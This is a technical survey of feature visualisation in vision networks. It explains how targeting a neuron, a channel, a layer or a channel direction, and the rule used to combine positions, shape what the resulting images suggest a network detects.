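# How the choice of neuron, channel, layer or direction shapes what feature visualisation claims

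## What feature visualisation is and why its target matters

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying what a neural network has learned from images. A researcher picks a part of the network, finds or synthesises images that make it respond strongly, and infers from them what it responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for bars of light at certain positions and angles. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues adapted the procedure to artificial networks in 2009 and called it activation maximisation.

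The position of the electrode determined which cell Hubel and Wiesel studied, but researchers can inspect every internal value in an artificial network. They therefore have to choose what to maximise: one value, a group of values, or a weighted mixture. That choice is the target of the visualisation.

### A layer as a grid and as a space

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of learned filters and applies every filter at every position of a grid laid over the image. The results of one filter across the grid form a channel. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, studied a classifier whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels on a grid of 13 by 13 positions. For each image, that layer produces 256 × 13 × 13 = 43,264 numbers, called activations.

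Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture such a layer as a block. Its width and height correspond to positions in the image, and its depth corresponds to channels. One cell of the block is a neuron, and a flat slice at a fixed depth is a channel. A column through the full depth at one position holds everything the layer has computed about that patch of the image.

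The 256 numbers in one of those columns can serve as the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has 256 dimensions, one per channel. A layer with only two channels is easier to draw. If one channel responds to fur and the other to curved edges, we can plot fur on the horizontal axis and curves on the vertical. Suppose a furry image patch lands at (3, 1) and a curvy one at (1, 3). We can then draw an arrow from the origin, with weight 0.6 on fur and 0.8 on curves, and measure how far each patch lies along it. The furry patch scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 and the curvy one scores 3.0. The curvy patch therefore ranks higher along the arrow, even though the furry patch scores three times as high on the fur axis.

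An arrow of this kind is a direction, meaning a set of weights for mixing channels. A single channel is a direction with only one non-zero weight. Both single channels and mixtures are legitimate targets, but as the toy example shows, different images can activate them most strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) asked in *Feature Visualization* whether we should expect the axes, which are the single channels, to be easier to interpret than other directions in the same space.

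Strictly, a neuron in a convolutional layer is one channel at one position, so the layer above has 43,264 neurons but only 256 channels. Papers rarely keep to this definition. *Feature Visualization* lists "neuron" and "channel" as separate things to maximise, but most of its pictures come from maximising channels, which it also calls neurons. In a footnote to their survey, Nguyen and colleagues treat "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" as interchangeable. In Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, "neuron" also covers the entries of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-describe a layer's activations. Those entries correspond to learned directions. A sentence such as "this neuron detects faces" can therefore be about a single spot in the image, a filter applied everywhere, or a mixture of hundreds of filters.

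### Making an image from noise

Activation maximisation adjusts the image while keeping the network's weights fixed. We write x for the image and a(x) for the single number that the target yields when the network processes x. How to reduce a grid of activations to a single number is a separate and important choice.

The procedure starts from an image of random noise. A forward pass through the network gives a(x). Backpropagation, the same calculation that networks use in training, then gives the gradient of a with respect to the pixels: for every pixel and colour, how much a would rise if that value went up slightly. For the 227 by 227 colour images of Yosinski's network that makes 154,587 numbers. The researcher moves the whole image a small step in that direction,

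x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t,

where ε is the step size, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps; Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000. The search climbs to some local peak of a, with no guarantee that it is the highest one.

The method mostly fails when run exactly like this. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The classifier labels it a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. Such images are full of high-frequency patterns, meaning fine detail that flips from one pixel to the next. The architecture seems to be part of the cause, because layers that skip or pool positions leave a checkerboard in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters tuned to the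 coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. To use both, the next layer would need larger weights on the fine-detail filters, which would then amplify fine detail when the gradient travels back to the pixels.

The remedy is regularisation, which means steering the optimisation towards more natural-looking images. One way is to subtract a penalty R(x) from a(x), such as total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to blur the image slightly, or shrink its pixel values, after each step. A third is to jitter, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still raise a(x) after these changes can build up. Many recent versions also adjust the image's frequency components instead of its pixels. The strongest option is to search only images that a separate generator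 network can produce, which gives the most photographic results.

Each of these adds something that did not come from the target. With a strong generator, it becomes hard to tell which parts of the picture reflect the network under study and which reflect the generator. *Feature Visualization* raises this worry, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to hand-designed penalties. Human taste also affects the pictures. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of regularisation settings and kept four whose pictures they found recognisable and complementary. This is a sensible way to get readable pictures, but it means that readability alone is weak evidence about the network.

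The procedure is the same whatever a(x) measures, as long as a(x) has a gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi apply it to vision transformers, which have no convolutional channels, by treating each hidden dimension as a channel. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the entries of a sparse autoencoder, with the usual noise, penalties and random transformations. The optimiser will return an image for any target, even a meaningless one.

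### Finding images instead of making them

An older and simpler way to answer the same question is to run a large set of photographs through the network and sort them by how strongly they activate the target. The photographs at the top of the list, often the first nine, are called the top images. They need no regularisation because they are real photographs, and the rest of the list shows what activates the target moderately or hardly at all. Researchers still use top images routinely. Chiaburu and colleagues, for example, start from the ten images that activate a target most and have a language model infer a concept from captions of five of them.

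If the photographs that activate a target most strongly all show a bird on a branch, we can't tell from them whether the target responds to the bird or the branch. Everything in a synthesised image is there because it raised the activation or because the regulariser favoured it, so a branch without a bird would suggest that the target responds to the branch.

A short list of top images can also miss some of what a channel responds to. Yosinski and colleagues pointed a live camera feed at their network and watched individual channels. The top nine images for channel 2 of the fifth layer were all dogs, but the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket, which the synthesised images partly showed. The top nine for channel 151 were all human faces, but it responded to cats and lions too. Neither the top images nor the synthesised ones would have settled what these channels respond to without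 the other kind or the live camera tests.

### A channel for cats, foxes and cars

Channel 151 responds to more than its top images suggest, but faces are still one concept. Other channels are harder to describe with a single concept. The standard example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a classifier that Google researchers trained on the ImageNet photo collection. This unit is a channel, although the literature usually calls it a neuron.

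*Feature Visualization* examines unit 55 by optimising several images at once, with an added term that rewards differences between them. When a channel responds to one kind of thing, the images show variations of it, such as the several kinds of ball produced for one channel in a later layer. For unit 55, they show cats, foxes and car bodies. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described the channel as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual property, but rejected the idea because the synthesised images contain recognisable eyes, whiskers and furry legs alongside shiny car fronts.

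A target is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Telling a polysemantic channel from a broad one takes some judgement, since "unrelated" means unrelated to a human observer, but Unit 55 is clearly polysemantic. From such cases *Feature Visualization* concludes that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". There are theories of why and when networks mix concepts in this way. If they are right, part of the confusion may come from visualising an axis when the cat concept and the car concept each lie along a direction that is not aligned with any axis.

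### Three claims people rest on a picture

Suppose a visualisation of some target shows a cat's face. People may take it to support any of three claims, and they often shift from one claim to another.

The activation claim is that the image activates the target strongly. It is the safest of the three claims because one forward pass can confirm it. However, the image may not show anything specific to the target. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" output will probably also activate the "impala" output, perhaps more strongly.

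The detection claim, that the target detects cat faces, covers all the images the network might be given, including those nobody looked at. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) state this kind of claim strictly: the target activates on all inputs that contain the concept and on no others. They tested 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a language model, GPT-2 XL. All 300 had scored well on a check that drew half its text from the neurons' top-activating examples. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanation, and only half of the phrases that activated them fitted it. A description of an image target can likewise fit the strongest examples and be a poor guide to the rest.

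Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualisation of images is inherently liable to mislead, because it approximates the point where a function reaches its maximum, and the maximum reveals very little about the function elsewhere. They consider an observer who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them, and who can use any rule to predict the unit's response to other images. They prove that, for any such rule, there is a function with the same extremes for which the rule errs on some image by at least half the distance between the highest and lowest values. Always guessing the midpoint would never err by more than that. The result holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions.

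This worst-case theorem rules out a guarantee but leaves open how often real channels behave so badly. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined the output units of an ordinary InceptionV1, where the right concept is known in advance because each unit stands for one class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for photographs of a class differed from those for the class's visualisation about as much as they differed from those for photographs of other classes. In the last third, the activations for the photographs and the visualisation became more similar. The network evidently processes synthesised images differently from photographs for most of the way to the target unit. This weakens any inference from the picture to how the network handles ordinary images, but it does not show that the pictures indicate the wrong concept, since these units do respond to their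 classes.

The use claim is that later layers take this target's activation as their signal for cat faces. A target could detect a concept perfectly even if nothing downstream relied on it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, distinguishes experiments on detection, which change the concept in the input and measure the target, from experiments on use, which change the target's activation and measure the network's output. Huang and colleagues ran the second kind of experiment on their language-model neurons, swapping in activations from other inputs, and found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes the general point that visualisation can reveal structure in activations without establishing that the network uses that structure.

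The claims about activation, detection and use can all hold for the same channel. InceptionV1 has channels that seem to detect curves, and Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that they do. One is that the synthesised images show curves, which supports the claim about activation. The evidence for detection comes from the images that activate the channels most, artificial curves drawn at many angles, and photographs rotated until one channel stops responding and its neighbour starts. The evidence for use comes from the network's weights, which show that later channels for circles and spirals draw on the curve channels in the way one would expect.

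A high value in unit 55 doesn't distinguish a cat from a car, so any later computation that needs the difference must also use other channels. It can do so because each channel in the next layer takes a weighted sum over many channels in this one. The network's real units may therefore be combinations of channels, which would make a single channel a poor target. This possibility motivates learning directions from data, although Chiaburu and colleagues describe the evidence as inconclusive on whether people can interpret these directions better.

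The activation claim is easy to establish for any target, since gradient ascent will find an image that strongly activates a neuron, a channel, a layer or an arbitrary direction not aligned with any one neuron. The open question is how far the detection and use claims depend on the choice of target.

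## Single positions, whole channels and whole layers

To visualise a channel, a researcher needs a rule for reducing its grid of activations to a single number, which gradient ascent then increases. Two people who use different rules for this spatial aggregation can form different ideas of what the same channel detects.

### Three objectives and their gradients

*Feature Visualization* lists three objectives for the inside of a network, which target a neuron, a channel and a layer. Let h(p, z) be the activation of channel z at position p in a layer with N positions.

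The neuron objective uses one position, p₀, and ignores the others:

a(x) = h(p₀, z).

When the objective is a channel's activation at a single position, its gradient reaches only the pixels that can influence that position. In an early layer these pixels form a small square, and only the regulariser changes the rest of the image. The result shows one instance of whatever pattern excites the channel. Researchers usually choose the centre position, as the software library Lucent does by default, because this keeps the pattern inside the frame. A grid with an even number of rows and columns has no exact centre, so Lucent uses the bottom right of the middle four positions.

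The channel objective averages over all positions:

a(x) = (1/N) Σ_p h(p, z).

The gradient of the channel objective is the average of the gradients at the N positions, so each position has the same weight, 1/N, however active it already is. The channel applies one filter everywhere, so a pattern that excites it in one corner will also excite it in another. Once the optimiser has drawn the pattern in one place, adding copies usually raises the mean more easily than strengthening the first. Lucent's *Native Objectives* gives this argument for expecting a repeated feature from the channel objective and a single instance from the neuron objective.

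The layer objective, also known as the DeepDream objective, adds up the squares of all activations in the layer, over every position and every channel:

a(x) = Σ_p Σ_z h(p, z)².

Some versions divide by the number of activations, which changes only the scale. The gradient is

∂a/∂x = 2 Σ_p Σ_z h(p, z) · ∂h(p, z)/∂x,

so each activation is its own weight. A channel with an activation of 10 pulls on the pixels with ten times the weight of a channel at 1, and a channel at 0 doesn't pull at all. Whatever is already active gets stronger.

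The textbook chapter *Learned Features* recommends visualising channels rather than individual neurons because networks often contain millions of neurons, and looking at every one would take too long. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) adds a theoretical reason: if a filter behaves the same way at every position, all the neurons in its channel represent the same concept. The paper describes this uniform behaviour as an assumption. It can fail near the borders of the image, for example, where part of the filter extends past the edge.

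### One channel at four positions

Suppose a channel has four positions. Image A produces the activations 8, 0, 0, 0 and image B produces 3, 3, 3, 3. Image A has the higher maximum (8 against 3) but the lower mean (2 against 3), so which image the channel responds to more depends on the measure used.

| Rule | Image A | Image B | Higher score | What a viewer would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
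| First position | 8 | 3 | A | The channel detects an object |
| Maximum | 8 | 3 | A | The channel detects an object |
| Sum of squares | 64 | 36 | A | The channel detects an object |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | B | The channel detects a texture |

Image A might contain one dog's face on a plain background, and image B might be covered in fur. Someone who saw only A would call the channel a dog-face detector, while someone who saw only B would call it a fur detector. Both images do activate the channel, and the two people would disagree about what it detects only because the aggregation rule was different.

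Image A ranks higher under the maximum when its peak exceeds 3, under the sum of squares when it exceeds 6, and under the mean when it exceeds 12. At exactly 12, one strong response has the same mean as four weak ones. Maximising the mean therefore maximises total activation, which an optimiser usually, but not necessarily, increases through repetition.

The rule for a single position has a different weakness, because its ranking of images depends on which position we choose. If we score the second position instead of the first, image A gets 0 and image B wins. This hardly matters for a synthesised image, because the optimiser can draw the face at whichever position we choose. The problem is serious for photographs, where a dog in the corner adds nothing to the score if the chosen position is elsewhere.

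A repeated pattern in a channel picture is therefore poor evidence that the channel detects a texture. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* identifies texture detectors for ice cream, bread and cauliflower. Those labels may well be right, but an object detector would also tend to produce repetition under the channel objective. A viewer can still recognise a repeated object if each copy is whole, and the same appendix names candles, balls, brass instruments and traffic lights in a later layer. Mistaking an object detector for a texture detector is more likely when a small part of the object, such as a patch of fur, moderately excites the channel by itself. The optimiser can then tile the image with that part and never draw the whole object. Making a second picture with the neuron objective is a way to check for this with little extra compute.

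### When the mean cancels the filter

The mean has a less obvious problem, which *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates with the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that subtracts the brightness on one side of a point from the brightness on the other.

A simpler filter shows the same effect. Suppose it subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and we apply it to a row of five pixels. The four responses are

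x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂, x₄ − x₃, x₅ − x₄,

and they add up to x₅ − x₁. Everything in the middle has cancelled. For the row 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, which contains a bright line, the responses are 0, 9, −9, 0. Their mean is 0, although the filter responded strongly in two places. An optimiser that maximised this mean would adjust the two end pixels and never draw an edge in between. In a full image, the paper concludes, the filter would look like a detector of colour patches with some pattern at the border.

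A nonlinear step before the mean prevents the cancellation. The usual one is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The responses then become 0, 9, 0, 0, with a mean of 2.25, so edges contribute to the mean again. According to the paper, a plain mean may be good enough after a ReLU.

But common tools often target channels before their ReLU. The tutorial for Lucid, the library that accompanies *Feature Visualization*, does this with InceptionV1. There is a good reason for it, since a ReLU has zero gradient wherever its output is zero, which can leave the optimiser with no gradient to follow. But by the algebra above, the mean of a channel before its ReLU depends on the last filter only through the sum of its weights for each incoming channel, apart from effects at the border. If the filter responds to an eye to the left of an ear, the mean depends on how much eye and ear the image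 contains, but not on their arrangement. A channel picture can therefore omit a spatial arrangement on which the channel depends, though this applies only to arrangements detected by the last filter, because the earlier layers have already applied their own ReLUs.

*Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* also objects to using a single position. The picture's size within the image depends on how many pixels can influence that position, so pictures from different layers or networks are hard to compare. As a compromise, the paper proposes taking the maximum within each small neighbourhood of the grid, then averaging those maxima. If we pool the four-position example in pairs, image A becomes 8, 0 with a mean of 4, and image B becomes 3, 3 with a mean of 3. Image A now scores higher, but an image with A's peak at all four positions would score higher still.

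### DeepDream

The layer objective began as a way to avoid choosing a feature. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gave a network a photograph, picked a layer, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected. They worded the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" A cloud that looks slightly like a bird weakly activates the channels that respond to birds. Each gradient step makes the cloud more like a bird, which raises those activations and gives them more weight in the next step, until a detailed bird appears in the sky.

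The notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* implements this with very little code. Its stated aim is to maximise the L2 norm of the layer's activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. One line sets the gradient at the layer equal to the activations themselves, which is the derivative of half the sum of squares. The difference doesn't matter, because both gradients point the same way and the notebook rescales each step. By default it runs ten steps at each of four image sizes, each 1.4 times as large as the one before, so that patterns from the small image can become parts of patterns in the large one.

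DeepDream weights each activation by its own value, so the starting photograph shapes the result. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and that birds and insects appeared among leaves. Starting from random noise removes this influence, and they describe such images as purely the result of the network. But squaring the activations still favours channels with large values. If one channel's typical values are ten times another's, its squares are a hundred times as large. A pattern can therefore be missing from a DeepDream image even though some channel in the layer detects it well.

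These images do show the kind of thing a layer responds to. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produced complex features and whole objects. Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed only that the technique gives "a qualitative sense of the level of abstraction" that a layer has reached, which seems about right.

### Why a layer image says nothing about its axes

The layer objective also stays the same when the axes of activation space are rotated, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. At each position, the activations of all the channels form a vector v, and the sum of their squares is the squared length of v. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates of v but not its length.

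In the toy layer with one channel for fur and one for curved edges, the furry patch was at (3, 1), and the squares of those values add up to 9 + 1 = 10. We can replace the two channels with two perpendicular mixtures of them. The first is the arrow from the earlier example, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, on which the patch scored 2.6. The second has weights −0.8 and 0.6, and the patch scores −1.8 on it. The squares of these scores are 6.76 and 3.24, which also add up to 10.

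In general, a rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity matrix, so

‖Rv‖² = vᵀRᵀRv = vᵀv = ‖v‖².

This holds at every position and for every image. The layer objective is therefore the same function of the pixels before and after the rotation. It has the same gradient, and gradient ascent from the same start will produce the same image. (The rotation here applies to the activations as the objective receives them, after any ReLU.)

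Suppose a DeepDream image of some layer is full of dog faces. The layer may have a channel for dog faces, or dog faces may correspond to a mixture of two hundred channels, none of which means anything alone. Rotating the layer's activations to turn one case into the other wouldn't change the image, so the image cannot support a claim about any individual channel or direction. A researcher could run the finished image through the network and record which channels it activates, but the evidence would then come from those measurements. Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* similarly distinguishes the team's earlier work, which showed what individual neurons do, from DeepDream, which showed only what is "interesting to the network".

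Software that carries the name DeepDream doesn't always use this formula, and the substitutes lack the property:

- **Sum of squares.** The Keras example by fchollet (2016), in *Deep Dream*, adds up squared activations in four layers, divides by the size of each layer and leaves out two positions at each border. Rotating the channels within any of the layers has no effect.
- **Plain mean.** TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial averages the activations without squaring them. This gives every channel the same weight, which amounts to choosing one fixed direction. For the furry patch the activations add up to 4 before the rotation and 0.8 after it.
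- **Mean of absolute values.** The library Xplique, whose documentation page is also called *Feature Visualization*, uses this by default for its layer objective and offers the plain mean as an option. The absolute values for the furry patch add up to 4 before the rotation and 4.4 after it.

An image from either of the last two formulas depends on the choice of axes, but it gives no information about any particular channel, because every channel enters the formula in the same way. Anyone comparing two "layer visualisations" needs to check which formula produced them.

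### Averaging before or after projecting

A similar piece of algebra matters for mixtures of channels. To score an image along a direction u, we can project the vector at each position onto u and average the results. We can also average the vectors first and project the average. The two orders give the same number, because both steps are linear:

(1/N) Σ_p u·v_p = u·((1/N) Σ_p v_p).

This equality saves a lot of storage. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) reduce each image to one averaged vector, search those vectors for directions, and rank the images along each direction. They get the same ranking as if they had projected every position separately and then averaged.

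The order does matter for a maximum. Suppose an image has fur at one position, with activations (4, 0), and curves at another, with (0, 4). Along the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8, the positions score 2.4 and 3.2, so the maximum is 3.2. If we take the maximum of each channel first, we get the vector (4, 4), which scores 5.6, higher than any position in the image. The image then ranks as if fur and curves occurred at the same position.

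A nonlinearity can also make the mean of the scores differ from the score of the averaged vector. If the second weight is changed to −0.8 and each score passes through a ReLU, the two positions give 2.4 and 0, with a mean of 1.2. The averaged vector, (2, 2), scores −0.4, which becomes 0 after the ReLU. Sparse autoencoder entries also pass through a nonlinear step, so feeding an autoencoder the average of an image's vectors can switch off an entry that would have been active at one of the positions.

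Averaging also discards information even where the algebra is exact. An image with fur in one corner and curves in another has the same average, (2, 2), as an image with a moderate amount of both everywhere. Directions fitted to averaged vectors can therefore reflect things that appear in the same photographs, such as aeroplanes and sky, as easily as things that appear in the same place.

### How studies choose top images

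Studies that rank photographs also differ in the rule they use. Klindt and colleagues use spatial means, following earlier human experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues. *Summit* (2019), a tool for finding the channels that matter most to each class, takes each channel's maximum over positions.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* describes a trade-off between ranking photographs by the sum and by the maximum. Ranking by the sum, which is equivalent to ranking by the mean on a grid of fixed size, tends to select photographs that show the concept in several places, while ranking by the maximum selects photographs with one strong, localised response. According to the paper, photographs chosen by the maximum are harder to interpret, because the concept may occupy only a small region and the viewer doesn't know where to look.

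Marking the region solves that problem, because someone who sees a highlighted wheel in a street scene has much less to guess than someone who sees the whole street. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) set a threshold for each channel so that only 0.5% of its activations, across all positions in all images, exceeded it. They could then mark the parts of each image where the channel was unusually active. When they asked people to judge a description of a channel, they showed them fifteen images with those parts highlighted.

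Other work tries to keep some of the information that a single rule discards. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) points out that a small but strongly activating feature can dominate the maximum, and that the mean confuses one high value with many low ones, so one of its options records the standard deviation alongside the mean. The grids 12, 0, 0, 0 and 3, 3, 3, 3 both have a mean of 3, but their standard deviations are about 5.2 and 0. The supplement to *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) considers four rules, including the average of local maxima, which behaves more like a maximum in high layers, where the grid is small and each neighbourhood covers much of it, and more like a mean in low layers. The same rule can therefore favour objects in one part of a network and textures in another.

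Vision transformers cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch. Many also compute an extra vector, the CLS token, that represents the whole image, so a researcher can use it instead of choosing how to combine the patch vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains most of its autoencoders on CLS tokens, whereas *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains on randomly sampled patches. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) trains both kinds on DINOv3. Its patch autoencoder has 16,384 entries and receives 256 vectors per image from the second-to-last layer. Its CLS autoencoder has 4,096 entries and receives one vector per image from the last layer.

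Chiaburu and colleagues train their autoencoders on patches and combine the patch values in two ways. They choose the top images for each entry by its mean over patches, but use its maximum for measures that need one value per image. If the four positions in the earlier example were patches, image B would rank first by the mean and image A by the maximum.

They also come closest to comparing patch-level and image-level targets numerically, using a monosemanticity score that is higher when the images that activate an entry resemble one another. Their patch-level autoencoders scored between 0.0004 and 0.106, and they cite roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for the image-level autoencoders in the paper that introduced the score. The gap is large, but the two sets of autoencoders differ in much more than the aggregation, including their networks and datasets. The score may also underrate patch-level entries.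 An entry could respond consistently to branches and still score badly, because photographs that contain a branch may otherwise have little in common.

No published experiment seems to have kept a channel fixed, varied only the aggregation rule, and measured whether people then named a different concept. *Neural Activation Patterns* compares aggregation rules for a method of grouping images that activate a layer in similar ways, and the supplement to *Concept Whitening* compares them for a method of training a network to align its axes with concepts chosen in advance. It is unknown how often the choice between a mean and a maximum changes what a channel appears to represent from an object to a texture.

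## Maximising a combination of channels

To visualise a direction that mixes several channels, a researcher gives each channel in a layer a weight and maximises the weighted sum of the activations. Let v be the vector of weights and h(p) the vector of activations at position p. The objective at one chosen position is

a(x) = v·h(p₀) = Σ_z v_z h(p₀, z),

and the average over all N positions is

a(x) = (1/N) Σ_p v·h(p).

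Lucent has one function for maximising a combination of channels at a single position and another for maximising its average over all positions. As with a single channel, using one position tends to produce one instance of a pattern, and using the average tends to repeat it. The gradient is the weighted sum of the individual channels' gradients. These weights stay fixed while the image changes, whereas DeepDream weights each activation's gradient by the activation itself. The optimiser suppresses channels with negative weights.

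The weights can be random or learned from data. A researcher can also set them by hand, choose them to pick out the channels that mattered for a prediction, or copy them from the activations a photograph produced.

### Long vectors that point the wrong way

The dot product v·h is the length of v times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. An image can therefore score highly because h points along v, or because h points somewhere else and is very long.

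In the toy layer with one channel for fur and one for curves, the direction v = (1, 0) targets fur. An image with activations (10, 10) has a dot product of 10 with v, and an image with activations (6, 0) has a dot product of 6. Maximising the dot product therefore favours the first image, even though it contains as much curve as fur, and a viewer might conclude that the direction stands for curly fur. Ordinary channel pictures have the same weakness, since (1, 0) is a single channel.

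Optimised images often activate more than just their target, as with the hartebeest image that also activates the impala output. In an example from *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a striped image activates a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. The cross detector would respond more strongly to crosses, so the striped image represents only the stripe detector well.

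Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, counter this by multiplying the dot product by a power of the cosine:

a(x) = (v·h)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖v‖ ‖h‖)ⁿ.

The exponent n controls how much the angle matters. The cosine is 0.71 for (10, 10) and 1 for (6, 0), which gives these scores:

| Exponent n | Score of (10, 10) | Score of (6, 0) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
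| 0 (dot product alone) | 10 | 6 | (10, 10) |
| 1 | 7.1 | 6 | (10, 10) |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | (6, 0) |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6 | (6, 0) |

The exponent n can change which image scores highest. If v has length 1, a vector at 45 degrees to v must be 1.4 times as long as one along v to match its score when n is 0, twice as long when n is 1, 2.8 times when n is 2, and 5.7 times when n is 4. The vector (10, 10) is about 2.4 times as long as (6, 0), so it scores lower than (6, 0) once n reaches 2.

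We can also see the effect in the gradient. Write c for the cosine and ĥ for h scaled to length 1. For v of length 1, the gradient of the objective with respect to h is

cⁿ [(n + 1) v − n c ĥ].

The first term pushes the activations towards v, and the second pushes them away from their current direction. At (10, 10), the gradient of the plain dot product is (1, 0), which doesn't change the curve activation. With n = 2 the gradient is (1, −0.5), so the next step increases the fur activation and reduces the curve activation.

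The cosine wouldn't work by itself, because activations of (0.06, 0) and (6, 0) have the same perfect cosine. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, keep the dot product for this reason and use an exponent of 4. The default in Xplique's *Feature Visualization* documentation is 2. These values seem to come from experience rather than theory, so two pictures of the same direction can differ just because they were made with different software.

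Where activations can be negative, an odd exponent could lead the optimiser to draw the opposite of the target. With n = 1, for example, the numerator is a square, so (−6, 0) scores as well as (6, 0). *Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook that reproduces Carter and colleagues' method, avoids this by replacing any cosine below 0.1 with 0.1.

Another way to limit unwanted activity is to match a vector instead of maximising along it. *The Mind's Eye* (2021) visualises the centres of clusters of activations, using only the strongest channels of each centre (30 in one example). It starts with a dot product but notes that this increases "feature entanglement", because many different changes to the image can raise the score. It therefore adds a second term to reduce the distance between the image's activations and the target.

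Distance and angle can favour different images. If the target is (6, 0), the squared distance is 36 for the activations (12, 0) and 25 for (6, 5), so distance favours the second image, which is full of curves. The cosine-weighted score with n = 2 is 12 for the first and about 3.5 for the second. Matching makes sense when we want to reproduce the strength of the activations as well as their mixture, and cosine weighting when only the mixture matters.

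### Adding two channels

The simplest mixture gives two channels equal weight. In *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" channel to a "mosaic" channel produces a black and white mosaic. The article compares this to arithmetic on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words.

An image with only one of the patterns can have a higher sum than an image with both. For example, activations of (8, 0) add up to 8, while activations of (3, 3) add up to 6. Cosine weighting reverses this order even with n = 1, giving scores of 4.0 and 4.2 along the direction that weights the channels equally. Because the objective averages over positions, an image with black and white shapes on the left and a colourful mosaic on the right can also score as well as one that blends them. A blended picture therefore suggests that the two patterns can coexist in one place, but it is weak evidence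 that the network uses black and white mosaics as such.

Some pairs of patterns can't coexist. Hamblin and colleagues mapped this for pairs of units in InceptionV1 by optimising images at 60 evenly spaced angles in the plane of the two activations, including angles where one or both activations are negative. They started from five noise patterns at each angle. They scaled each unit's activation by the highest value reached by optimising that unit alone, and plotted the results over the activations that ImageNet photographs produce.

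In an early layer, the pair with the most negative correlation responded to gratings in opposite orientations, and the optimiser could hardly activate both units at once. It could activate other pairs together even though they rarely fired together on photographs. Two pairs with no correlation on photographs also differed from each other. In one, increasing the first unit's activation reduced the second's proportionally, while in the other the units could reach almost any combination of activations with little loss. Correlations on photographs would not have been enough to distinguish these cases. However, an optimiser's failure to find an image doesn't prove that none exists, and the paper covers only a few pairs.

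### Interpolating between two channels

Interpolation shifts the weight gradually from one channel to the other. For activations a₁ and a₂ the objective is

a(x) = (1 − t) a₁(x) + t a₂(x),

with t moving from 0 to 1 over a row of images. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes a practical problem with this. Every run starts from different noise, so an eye may be in the top left of one image and the bottom right of the next, and these differences in layout swamp the effect of the changed weights.

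The article's solution is to build each image from two parts, one that belongs to that image alone and one, usually coarser, that the whole row shares:

Pᵢ = σ(P_unique,ᵢ + P_shared),

where σ squeezes the values into the permitted range. This leaves the objective alone but makes the optimiser more likely to settle on images with similar layouts. *Feature Visualization* also adds a small term that rewards neighbouring images for producing similar activations in earlier layers, which does change the objective. Some of the smoothness in a row of interpolated images therefore comes from the method. It is not evidence that the network itself has a smooth path between two concepts.

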